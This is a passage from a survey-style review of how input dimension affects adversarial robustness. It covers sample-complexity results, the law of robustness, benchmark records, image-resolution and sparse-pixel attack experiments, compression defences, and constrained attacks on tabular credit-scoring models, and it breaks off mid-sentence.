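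| d | Ordinary accuracy after one example | ε that brings accuracy to chance after one example | Examples needed to beat chance at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 99.9% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | 0.08 | 48 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging gives 99% robust accuracy, for ε up to ¼, once the number of examples N is a large enough multiple of ε²√d. They also proved that no learning method achieves robust accuracy noticeably better than chance with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples.

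The second proof starts from how accurately the means can be estimated from N examples. The best estimate of each mean has a typical size of √(N/(σ² + N)), or about 0.2 in the example with d = 10,000 and N = 1. The attacker subtracts these estimates from every input in class +1 and adds them to every input in class −1. The two classes then look identical given only those N examples, so no method can tell them apart. The attack needs an ε as large as the largest of the d estimates, which is where the logarithm comes from.

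More data removes this vulnerability, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' model of many weak features even unlimited data cannot. But the number of examples needed grows as √d only because of how the noise grows. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as d^(1/4) so that one example is only just enough for ordinary accuracy at every d, which makes each feature weaker evidence as d rises. If σ stayed at 5, five examples would be enough to beat chance at ε = 0.5 for any d. Copying features would not raise the number of examples needed either, because it multiplies the score and the attacker's shift by the same factor.

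#### When features are binary

The second model shows that the amount of data needed for robustness depends on the type of data. Every feature is +1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. With 10,000 features that each match 60% of the time, one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

Each feature's average is only 0.2 from zero, so even a linear classifier with perfect weights drops to chance accuracy at ε = 0.2. Against weaker attacks of the same order, a linear classifier needs about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying avoids both problems. This non-linear step undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for 99% robust accuracy at every ε below 1.

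Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly binary. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread over the whole range.

Their other experiments support the general claim that robustness takes more data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the number of training images grew. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. These experiments varied the number of images but not d, so they don't test the √d dependence.

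Without adversarial training, more data may not steadily improve robustness. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary networks on increasingly large datasets, adding generated images once the real ones ran out. Robustness fell, then rose. They regard the rise as genuine, but by then the networks were so confident that their gradients had almost vanished, which can make a gradient attack fail even if the decision boundary has not moved.

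### The law of robustness

A model with about N parameters can usually fit N training examples, since that amounts to solving N equations in N unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about N·d parameters if the labels are partly random. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the model's steepest slope. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, any model with p parameters whose average squared training error is at least η below the noise level σ² satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

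Lipschitz constant ≥ (η/σ) · √(N·d/p)

Here σ² is the variance of the random part of the labels. For MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and d = 784, the square root is 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at 47 million parameters.

The slope depends on how the inputs are scaled. If a typical feature has size 1, inputs have length √d, every slope is smaller by a factor of √d, and the square root becomes √(N/p), which doesn't depend on d. In this law too, a larger d makes a model of fixed size more vulnerable when perturbations are measured per feature, but not when they are measured by total ℓ2 length.

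#### Why smooth fitting is expensive

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure: for any function f with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, a function with L = 1 stays within a few hundredths of its average at most points. If the labels are random, +1 or −1, such a function can't be near +1 on a good share of inputs and near −1 on another. Its chance of fitting one example is at most about exp(−d/L²), and its chance of fitting all N is about exp(−N·d/L²).

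A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the data by luck, p must be at least N·d/L², and rearranging this gives the law. The count covers every function the parameters can express, so the law holds however the model is trained. Bubeck and Sellke note that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, is not a practical way around it.

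Without the noise, the conclusion can fail. If every feature is below 0.4 in one class and above 0.6 in the other, a linear classifier can fit any number of examples smoothly with d + 1 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

Isoperimetry is the more doubtful assumption for photographs, because average brightness is a smooth function of the image yet varies widely from one photograph to another. Bubeck and Sellke allow for data made up of several clusters that each satisfy isoperimetry. They also prove that on suitably curved surfaces the law holds with the surface's intrinsic dimension in place of d.

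*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, report that the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order N^(1/d), which gets weaker as d rises. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, N^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound is nearly useless. The growth with d in the original law therefore comes from the isoperimetry assumption.

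Later work has extended the law to other settings. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it for two-layer ReLU networks without limiting the size of the weights, although the law does require such a limit for three-layer networks. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, again with about N·d parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and examples that are not independent, among other cases.

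### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With d = 784, the law gives 47 million parameters, so they replaced d with an "effective dimension" of between 15 and 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, they used an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks already trained robustly on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

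They call this comparison highly speculative, and the result depends heavily on the choice of dimension:

| Dataset | Training images | Dimension used | Parameters (N × dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784, every pixel | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150, Bubeck and Sellke's range | 0.9 to 9 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 200,000, every pixel value | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 700 to 7,000, implied by their estimate | 10 to 100 billion |
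| ImageNet | 14 million | 26 to 43, Pope and colleagues' intrinsic dimension | 0.4 to 0.6 billion |

With Pope and colleagues' figures, existing networks would already be large enough. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason for using a higher dimension, because data confined to a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions, but nobody has measured the right value for photographs. The number of images is also uncertain. The usual ImageNet benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, and using that number would cut every ImageNet figure in the table by a factor of ten.

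### Necessary but not sufficient

A network can have the minimum number of parameters that the law requires and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. For 50,000 images and an intrinsic dimension of 26, the law would require 1.3 million parameters. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied has about 36 million, yet its robust accuracy was zero. Sun and colleagues similarly found that enlarging ordinarily trained networks helped against weaker attacks but brought no real robustness.

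A smooth fit to the training data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that N·(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit N examples in d dimensions smoothly. Their model stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right sign on each. In high dimensions, nearly every new input is too far from the stored examples to fall on any bump, so the model outputs zero and can't classify it.

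A large Lipschitz constant doesn't mean that typical inputs are easy to attack, because the model's slope may be steepest far from any real input. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a function can fit all the training examples and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between training error, smoothness and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues prove one connection. No model's average squared error on new inputs can fall below the noise level. If that level is 0.04 and a model's training error is 0.01, an attack that moves the model's output by at most 0.05 can raise the training error to at most (0.1 + 0.05)², or 0.0225, but the robust test error is still at least 0.04. Fitting the noise smoothly therefore makes a model look more robust on its training data than it is.

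### What more data and larger networks have achieved

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255 has risen well above Mądry and colleagues' 46%. RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained with additional unlabelled photographs at 59.53%. Later networks were trained on millions of synthetic images made by generators trained on CIFAR-10.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, separated the effect of the synthetic images from that of network size. With the transformer and its training length held fixed, raising the share of synthetic images from none to 90% increased robust accuracy against PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%. In a separate comparison against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, roughly tripling the number of parameters increased robust accuracy only from 71.3%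 to 72.2%. Training the smaller network three times as long helped slightly more, and training the larger network much longer gave 74.97%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas to networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, adversarially trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The simplest form, for perfectly realistic synthetic images, is

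loss = E + A/p^α + B/N^β

where p is the number of parameters, N the number of images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted exponents were nearly equal, so data and parameters should grow at about the same rate. With the same computing budget as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, a network with 79 million trained on more images did about one percentage point better. Their largest network reached 73.71%.

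The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's largest run. That would take 25,000 GPUs about 3,000 years. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but it suggests that scaling alone is impractical.

Part of the remaining error may come from the attacked images rather than the networks. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. With GPT-4 as a fourth labeller, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed their original class. Excluding these, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. So a budget of 8/255, which most experimenters treat as too small to change the true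 label, sometimes changes it when the attacked network is already fairly robust.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more favourable trend for model size, with the attack success rate falling by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker tests than an attack that follows the network's gradient.

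#### Records in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the networks on RobustBench with the best ordinary ones. As of July 2026, the newest entry in the ranking dated from 2024. The leaders were:

| Dataset | Classes | d | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that network | Best ordinary accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
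| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 150,000 | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, plus a step after training that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and ordinary networks comes from older or smaller architectures. When Bunzel compared networks with the same or similar architectures, the robust ones' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the attack.

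#### Whether d explains the differences

The records do not isolate the effect of d. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of features and training images and the same perturbation limit, yet their best robust accuracies differ by 30 points. ImageNet has about 49 times as many features, and its best robust accuracy falls between theirs, but it also has far more training images and classes, and its perturbation limit is half as large.

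Xiong and colleagues concluded from their survey that robust training needs more examples when inputs have more features. Testing this on photographs would require varying the image size while keeping the classes, the number of network parameters and the change allowed per pixel fixed, then measuring how many training images each size needs. Under Schmidt and colleagues' model, larger images should need more training examples only if the extra pixels add new, weak evidence about the class, and not if they just repeat neighbouring pixels.

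## Image experiments that vary resolution or the number of changeable pixels

Most experiments on input dimension use images, for practical reasons. Every pixel value has the same unit and range, so the same perturbation budget can apply to all of them. People can check by eye that a small change hasn't altered the correct label. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, so an attacker can compute exact gradients. An experimenter can also vary the input dimension d by saving the same picture at different sizes.

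The extra pixels in a higher-resolution image mostly repeat information from their neighbours, so resolution experiments don't test inputs in which every new feature brings independent evidence. The linear argument predicts the largest effect for those inputs. The experiments also leave out features with different units, categorical features, and models without gradients, such as decision trees.

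### Enlarging pictures by copying pixels

The simplest way to raise the number of input features is to copy each pixel into a block, but experiments that do this seem to conflict. Enlarging images of digits did not reduce the per-pixel change needed to fool Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, whereas enlarging CIFAR-10 images made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks more vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues got both results from one experiment on MNIST digits enlarged from 28 to 56 and 112 pixels a side. They first proved that if changes of ℓ2 length ε can fool every possible classifier on at least a given share of some class of digits, then changes of length b·ε can fool every classifier on at least the same share when the digits are b times as large on each side. The converse also holds. Per pixel, a change of length b·ε on the large digits is the same size as a change of length ε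 on the small ones.

Any classifier for large digits can also classify small ones if each pixel is first copied into a b × b block. This copying turns an attack of length ε on the small digit into one of length b·ε on the large digit. Similarly, a classifier for small digits can classify large ones if each block is first averaged into one pixel. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, so a change of length b·ε to the large digit becomes one of length at most ε on the small digit.

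Ordinary networks were much less robust than this limit allows, and they were far easier to fool on larger digits, even when attacks were measured by total ℓ2 length. For adversarially trained networks, each doubling of the image's side doubled the length of the attack needed, which matches the theorem's pattern. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks came from weak training. They also suspected that the adversarially trained networks were close to the theoretical limit. The doubling is poor evidence for that, because any classifier that averages the blocks would show it, however fragile it was on the original digits.

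The conflicting results make sense once one looks at how a classifier divides its weight among the copies of a pixel. Suppose each side grows eightfold, so that 64 copies replace each pixel:

| How gradient entries shrink | Size of each entry | Change per pixel needed | Total ℓ2 length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/d (weight shared evenly among copies) | 1/64 of the original | unchanged | 8 times as long |
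| As 1/√d (standard random weights) | 1/8 of the original | 1/8 of the original | unchanged |

Training determines which row applies. The copies of a pixel always have the same value, so gradient descent on a linear model changes their weights by the same amount, and any differences between their starting weights survive training. These differences have no effect on real images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. The differences are leftover weights along directions in which the data doesn't vary, so the gradient account and the codimension account describe the same weakness here.

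An SVM's penalty on squared weights removes differences between the weights on copies of the same input, because splitting a weight evenly gives the smallest sum of squares. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of absolute weights, which discourages copies from having weights with opposite signs.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets with nearly the same number of input features. An enlarged MNIST digit has 3,136 features and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Input dimension can't explain this gap, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the photographs. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels probably also contribute to it.

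### The same photographs at several resolutions

Sun and colleagues resized MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and trained ordinary networks at each size. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but very small images were also less robust, except under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change. They attribute the drop at very small sizes to overfitting, because accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. Shrinking an image lowers d but also removes details that separate the classes, which makes the task harder.

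Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided copied pixels by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used the three datasets from their localisation measurements: VegSeed (4,500 images), Food-30 (15,000 images) and ResynthDB (17,411 images). The task in ResynthDB is to match each image to its generator.

They trained 16 networks for each collection and size, 192 in total. Each network combined one of four architectures (MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder) with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or a denoising step. The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, with no effective limit on the size of the perturbation. For each network, they report the MSE within which 90% of attacks succeeded.

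The table gives this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size, with the corresponding total length:

| Collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | Fall in MSE | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

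The trend is very consistent. For the 32 combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the necessary MSE fell in 94 of the 96 steps from one size to the next.

The number of input features, d, rises 39-fold from the smallest images to the largest. Under the √d law, the change per pixel needed to fool a network should fall as 1/√d and the MSE as 1/d, so the MSE should fall 39-fold while the total length of the change stays constant. For the most robust networks, the MSE fell by less than this in every dataset. On Food-30, it fell roughly as 1/√d rather than 1/d.

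Individual networks varied a great deal. The fall in MSE between 64×64 and 400×400 pixels was:

| Network | Food-30, ordinary training | Food-30, adversarial training | ResynthDB, ordinary training | ResynthDB, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28-fold | 14-fold | 92-fold | 342-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 132-fold | 235-fold |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 13-fold | 8.4-fold | 23-fold |
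| CLIP-based | 6.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 26-fold | 26-fold |

A law that leaves out architecture and task can't explain a range from 5 to 342. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues. Identifying an image generator depends on faint traces, whereas food is recognisable from large shapes. This fits the weak-features model, in which an attacker needs only a small change per feature if each feature carries little evidence.

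The √d law may not apply to these networks, because MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet end by averaging each channel over all remaining positions. ResNet-50 averages over 2×2 positions for a 64×64 picture and 13×13 for a 400×400 one. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem on average pooling, the extra averaging for the larger picture would divide the gradient by 6.5. In an untrained network without residual connections, this would roughly cancel the 6.25-fold growth expected from the √d law. The measured trend would then have to come from training or the pictures rather than the starting weights.

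Some attacks are too small to matter in practice. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400×400 pixels, the typical change was about 0.06 of a brightness step in an 8-bit image. If a change that small were spread evenly across the pixels, rounding would erase it when the image was saved.

#### What else changed with resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues retrained the three convolutional architectures on the new pictures after they had been pretrained on ImageNet. Such pretraining normally uses one picture size, a few hundred pixels a side. Objects in a 64×64 picture cover far fewer pixels than objects in pictures of that size. The four sizes therefore didn't match the pretraining pictures equally well, and it isn't clear which way this biases the comparison.

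The CLIP-based networks resize every picture to 224×224 pixels, so their encoder always receives 150,528 values and they don't test the effect of the network's input dimension. The necessary MSE still fell as the pictures got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't specify whether the attack changed the picture before or after resizing, but the results for the largest pictures hint that it was before. The encoder receives nearly the same picture from 256×256 pixels as from 400×400. Yet with ordinary training, the MSE fell 1.8-fold between these sizes on Food-30 and 2.6-fold on ResynthDB, while the number of pixels rose 2.4-fold. If the attack came before resizing, most of this fall could come from spreading a change of similar length over more pixels.

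Choosing the most robust network at each size also mixes architectures. For ResynthDB, the most robust network was MobileNet at the two smaller sizes, EfficientNet at 256×256 and the CLIP-based network with JPEG compression at 400×400. The 23-fold fall is therefore between two different networks. With the architecture and defence held fixed, MSE fell 342-fold for the MobileNet chosen at the smallest size and 7.4-fold for the CLIP-based network with JPEG compression. Food-30 avoids this problem because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size.

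The adversarial training may also have been weaker on larger pictures. Its attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that was the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for this kind of attack, the total change could not exceed 2.0 for a picture of any size. Spread evenly, that is 4.6/255 per pixel value for a 64×64 picture and 0.7/255 for a 400×400 one. Weaker training can't explain the whole trend, since ordinary networks showed it too.

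Accuracy on unaltered images usually rose with resolution. So although the correct answers of a network for large pictures were easier to overturn, it could still classify more images correctly than a network for small pictures when attacks were very weak.

#### Targeted attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured the cost of forcing a particular wrong label. The table shows how many times as large the MSE had to be for a targeted attack as for an untargeted one, averaged over target classes, with the hardest target in brackets:

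| Collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 (6.3) | 3.3 (4.5) | 2.2 (3.0) | 2.3 (3.2) |
| Food-30 | 3.6 (5.5) | 3.2 (5.0) | 2.9 (4.2) | 2.6 (4.4) |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 (6.5) | 2.3 (3.4) | 2.5 (3.7) | 3.9 (6.5) |

Targeted attacks thus require fairly small changes. Since length grows with the square root of the MSE, even the hardest target needed a change only about 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The attacks succeeded for every pair of classes.

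The evidence that the relative difference between the two MSEs disappears in high dimensions is weaker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the absolute difference shrinks as images get larger, as their theorem would suggest. But both MSEs were shrinking, so the difference would have shrunk even if their ratio had stayed constant. The ratio fell steadily on average only for Food-30, and for ResynthDB it ended above its starting value. The researchers attribute the late rise to numerical error in very small perturbations.

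In their proof, choosing the target adds the same ℓ2 length at every d. The measured addition rose from about 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB, but fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed. These measurements don't follow the proof's pattern, but they don't contradict it, because the proof gives only an upper limit and relies on assumptions that these pictures don't meet.

### Attacks on a fraction of the pixels

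Another way to study dimension is to keep the network fixed and limit how many of its inputs the attacker can change. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, chose k of the d pixel values at random for each image and let PGD change only those. They found that, for a given network, the success rate depends almost entirely on one quantity,

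ε · (k/d)^(1/q)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an attack with an ℓp budget. For ℓ∞ attacks it equals ε·k/d, and for ℓ2 attacks it equals ε·√(k/d).

A linear model gives the same formula. An attacker who can change only some features can flip the sign of the score if

ε · ‖w_k‖_q ≥ |score|

where w_k is the list of weights on those features. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖w_k‖₁ is the sum of k absolute weights. If the attacker's features are a random selection, that sum averages k/d of the sum over all the features. For an ℓ2 attack, the average sum of the k squared weights is k/d of the full sum, and taking the square root gives a length of about √(k/d) of the original.

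The formula shows how much budget can make up for lost access:

| Share of pixel values the attacker can change | ℓ∞ budget equivalent to 1/255 on all of them | ℓ2 length equivalent to 1 on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/255 | 1 |
| 25% | 4/255 | 2 |
| 10% | 10/255 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100/255 | 10 |

Under either budget, an attacker who can change only 1% of the values has to change each of them 100 times as much as one who can change all of them.

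Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each, they plotted the success rate against ε for many values of k. The curves lay far apart, but rescaling ε by the formula made them almost coincide for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On MNIST with ℓ2 attacks, they also tried random directions that mix all the pixels and got similar results.

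The success rate reportedly dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the pixel values. This threshold depends on the budget, which is the most the attacker may change each value. If a budget of 1/255 is ten times what an attack needs, losing control of 90% of the pixels has little effect on the success rate, but losing even half of them lowers it noticeably when the budget is barely enough.

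For ℓ1 attacks, the formula predicts no dependence on k, because an ℓ1 attack on a linear model changes only the most sensitive feature. This prediction was roughly right when the attacker controlled a large share of the pixels, but it fails for a small random selection, which will probably miss the most sensitive ones. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction based on the largest of k random weights, which helped for very small k but overcorrected for somewhat larger values.

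The fit supports the linear argument, at least for random sets of pixels. The bound behind Shafahi and colleagues' cube theorem doesn't suggest the same pattern, since for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks it contains ε but not the number of dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this a contradiction, because the theorem guarantees a minimum success rate and doesn't predict the actual one.

Godfrey and colleagues also infer that restricting an attacker to k directions is effectively the same as giving the model only k inputs. That would be true if weights stayed the same size as the number of inputs, d, changed, but in standard networks they don't. If a neuron has 150,528 inputs and random weights of typical size 1/√d, an ℓ∞ attacker who controls 3,072 of the inputs can shift its output by about 6ε. If the neuron had only those 3,072 inputs, its weights would be larger and the attacker could shift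 the output by about 44ε. In general, the shift is proportional to k/√d, so adding inputs that the attacker can't change makes such a neuron harder to attack. The experiments varied k but kept d fixed, so they don't show how vulnerability depends on the number of inputs.

Results for randomly selected pixels also describe an average case. An attacker who can choose the most sensitive pixels will need fewer of them, and one who controls only unimportant pixels may fail even when the formula predicts success.

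### Defences that reduce dimension

If unused or weakly informative directions make a model vulnerable, removing them before classification should reduce that vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues suggested this as a possible defence, provided that classification stays accurate with the smaller representation and the peak density of the classes doesn't rise greatly.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, reduced the number of input features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They trained classifiers on only the leading directions. On MNIST and a dataset for recognising human activities, this roughly doubled the resources needed for a successful attack, even when the attacker knew about the defence. It usually lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 0.5 to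 2 percentage points. A network's first layer could learn to ignore the other directions, but ordinary training does not encourage this.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested the defence on MNIST with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Bhagoji and colleagues had also used. They trained 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 directions. The most robust kept 25, and fooling it took a change almost three times as long as fooling the network that kept all 784. But a convolutional network with no defence was even more robust and also more accurate.

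To separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture, they reduced the digits to their leading directions, turned the result back into images and trained a convolutional network on those. It was no more robust than one trained on the original digits. This suggests that removing directions mainly repairs a weakness of fully connected networks, which have separate weights for pixels that hardly ever vary. The attacker could still fool the convolutional network through the remaining directions, so attacks don't need the unused ones.

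Lossy compression is a related idea. JPEG returns a picture with the same number of pixels but discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's pattern. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, recount that early work found JPEG very effective, until Shin and Song bypassed it by replacing its rounding step with a smooth approximation that gives useful gradients. Räber and colleagues tested several compression methods on ImageNet against attacks adapted to each one. Two of them, CRDR and MRIC, are neural networks with a setting for realism, which controls how far they fill in plausible detail that compression has removed. A ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was:

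| Compression | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

Discarding information did little by itself, since JPEG compression failed almost completely. Robustness improved when the method put realistic detail back. Räber and colleagues argue that this brings pictures closer to those the classifier was trained on and obscures the attacker's pattern. They tested whether the realistic methods merely hide useful gradients and concluded that these methods don't, though they expect better attacks to be possible. The best of these results is still well below the 62% robust accuracy that adversarial training has reached on ImageNet at 4/255.

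JPEG compression did little to protect Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' networks on Food-30 either, although they trained those networks on compressed images. The MSE needed to fool a network with JPEG was 0.4 to 1.9 times that for the same architecture without it, depending on the architecture and image size. Adversarial training raised the MSE needed to fool ResNet-50 by a factor of 23 to 42.

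Compression can help an attacker who can alter the compressed data directly. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) found such attacks much more effective than attacks on pixels with the same nominal budget. The paper's explanation is that compression discards information and so moves inputs closer to the decision boundary. However, the comparison depends on how the budget is measured, because a change of a given size in the compressed data may not change the picture by the same amount.

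## Tabular data and finance as a test with fewer features

A table used for lending or fraud detection may have only 30 columns, most of which record separate facts. Researchers have successfully attacked many models for such tables, which should be hard to do if adversarial examples depend mainly on a large number of features. However, some attacks allowed much larger changes per feature than image attacks do, and some altered columns that no real applicant could change. The results therefore depend on what counts as a small change to a table.

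### What a small change means in a table

Unlike pixels, the columns of a loan table have different units and ranges. Adding 1 to a number of bankruptcies matters far more than adding 1 to an income in dollars. Researchers therefore rescale the columns before they set ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation. Some divide each column by its standard deviation, so that an ε of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. Others map each column's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, so that the same ε means a tenth of the range.

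The two scales, standard deviation and full range, differ greatly when a column has outliers. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, studied nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Annual income in these records has a standard deviation of about $62,000 and a maximum of $8.7 million, so a tenth of the standard deviation is about $6,200, while a tenth of the full range is about $870,000.

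Categories don't allow small changes. Most models receive a category as one column per option, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others (one-hot encoding). A record with 0.9 for "36 months" and 0.1 for "60 months" doesn't describe a real loan. Applicants also don't control some other columns, such as credit-bureau records.

Rules also link columns to one another. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, give the one for loan instalments:

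instalment = amount · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. Suppose someone applies for $12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, so the instalment is $398.57. The applicant earns $64,000 a year and pays $900 a month on other debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 16.9%. A credit bureau lists ten open accounts.

| Change | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
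| Amount falls to $11,500 and instalment to $381.96 | yes | the figures still satisfy the formula |
| Instalment falls to $381.96, amount and term stay the same | no | the figures contradict each other |
| Income rises to $67,000 and the debt ratio falls to 16.1% | yes, if the lender doesn't check income | the ratio matches the new income |
| Income rises to $67,000, debt ratio stays at 16.9% | no | the ratio no longer matches |
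| Term becomes 90% "36 months" and 10% "60 months" | no | no such term exists |
| Open accounts fall from ten to nine | no | the applicant can't edit the bureau's record |

The first change is small by either scale. In the Lending Club data, $500 is 0.06 standard deviations of the loan amount, and $16.61 is 0.07 standard deviations of the instalment. But a smaller loan may be easier to repay, so a model might be right to change its answer. A false income doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay. The correct label of an altered loan application is whether the borrower would have repaid, and nobody can check that by looking at the application, as they could with an altered photograph.

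### Attacks that obey the rules

Early attacks on tabular models often ignored these limits. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that a 2019 attack by Ballet and colleagues disregarded column types, and that several later attacks handled categories but not the relationships between columns. Ghamizi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that credit applicants control only some of a model's inputs, because the lender computes others internally.

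Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, introduced CAA, an attack that takes four kinds of constraint into account: which columns the attacker can change, the range of each column, its type, and its relations with other columns. Each relation becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. For the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the penalty is

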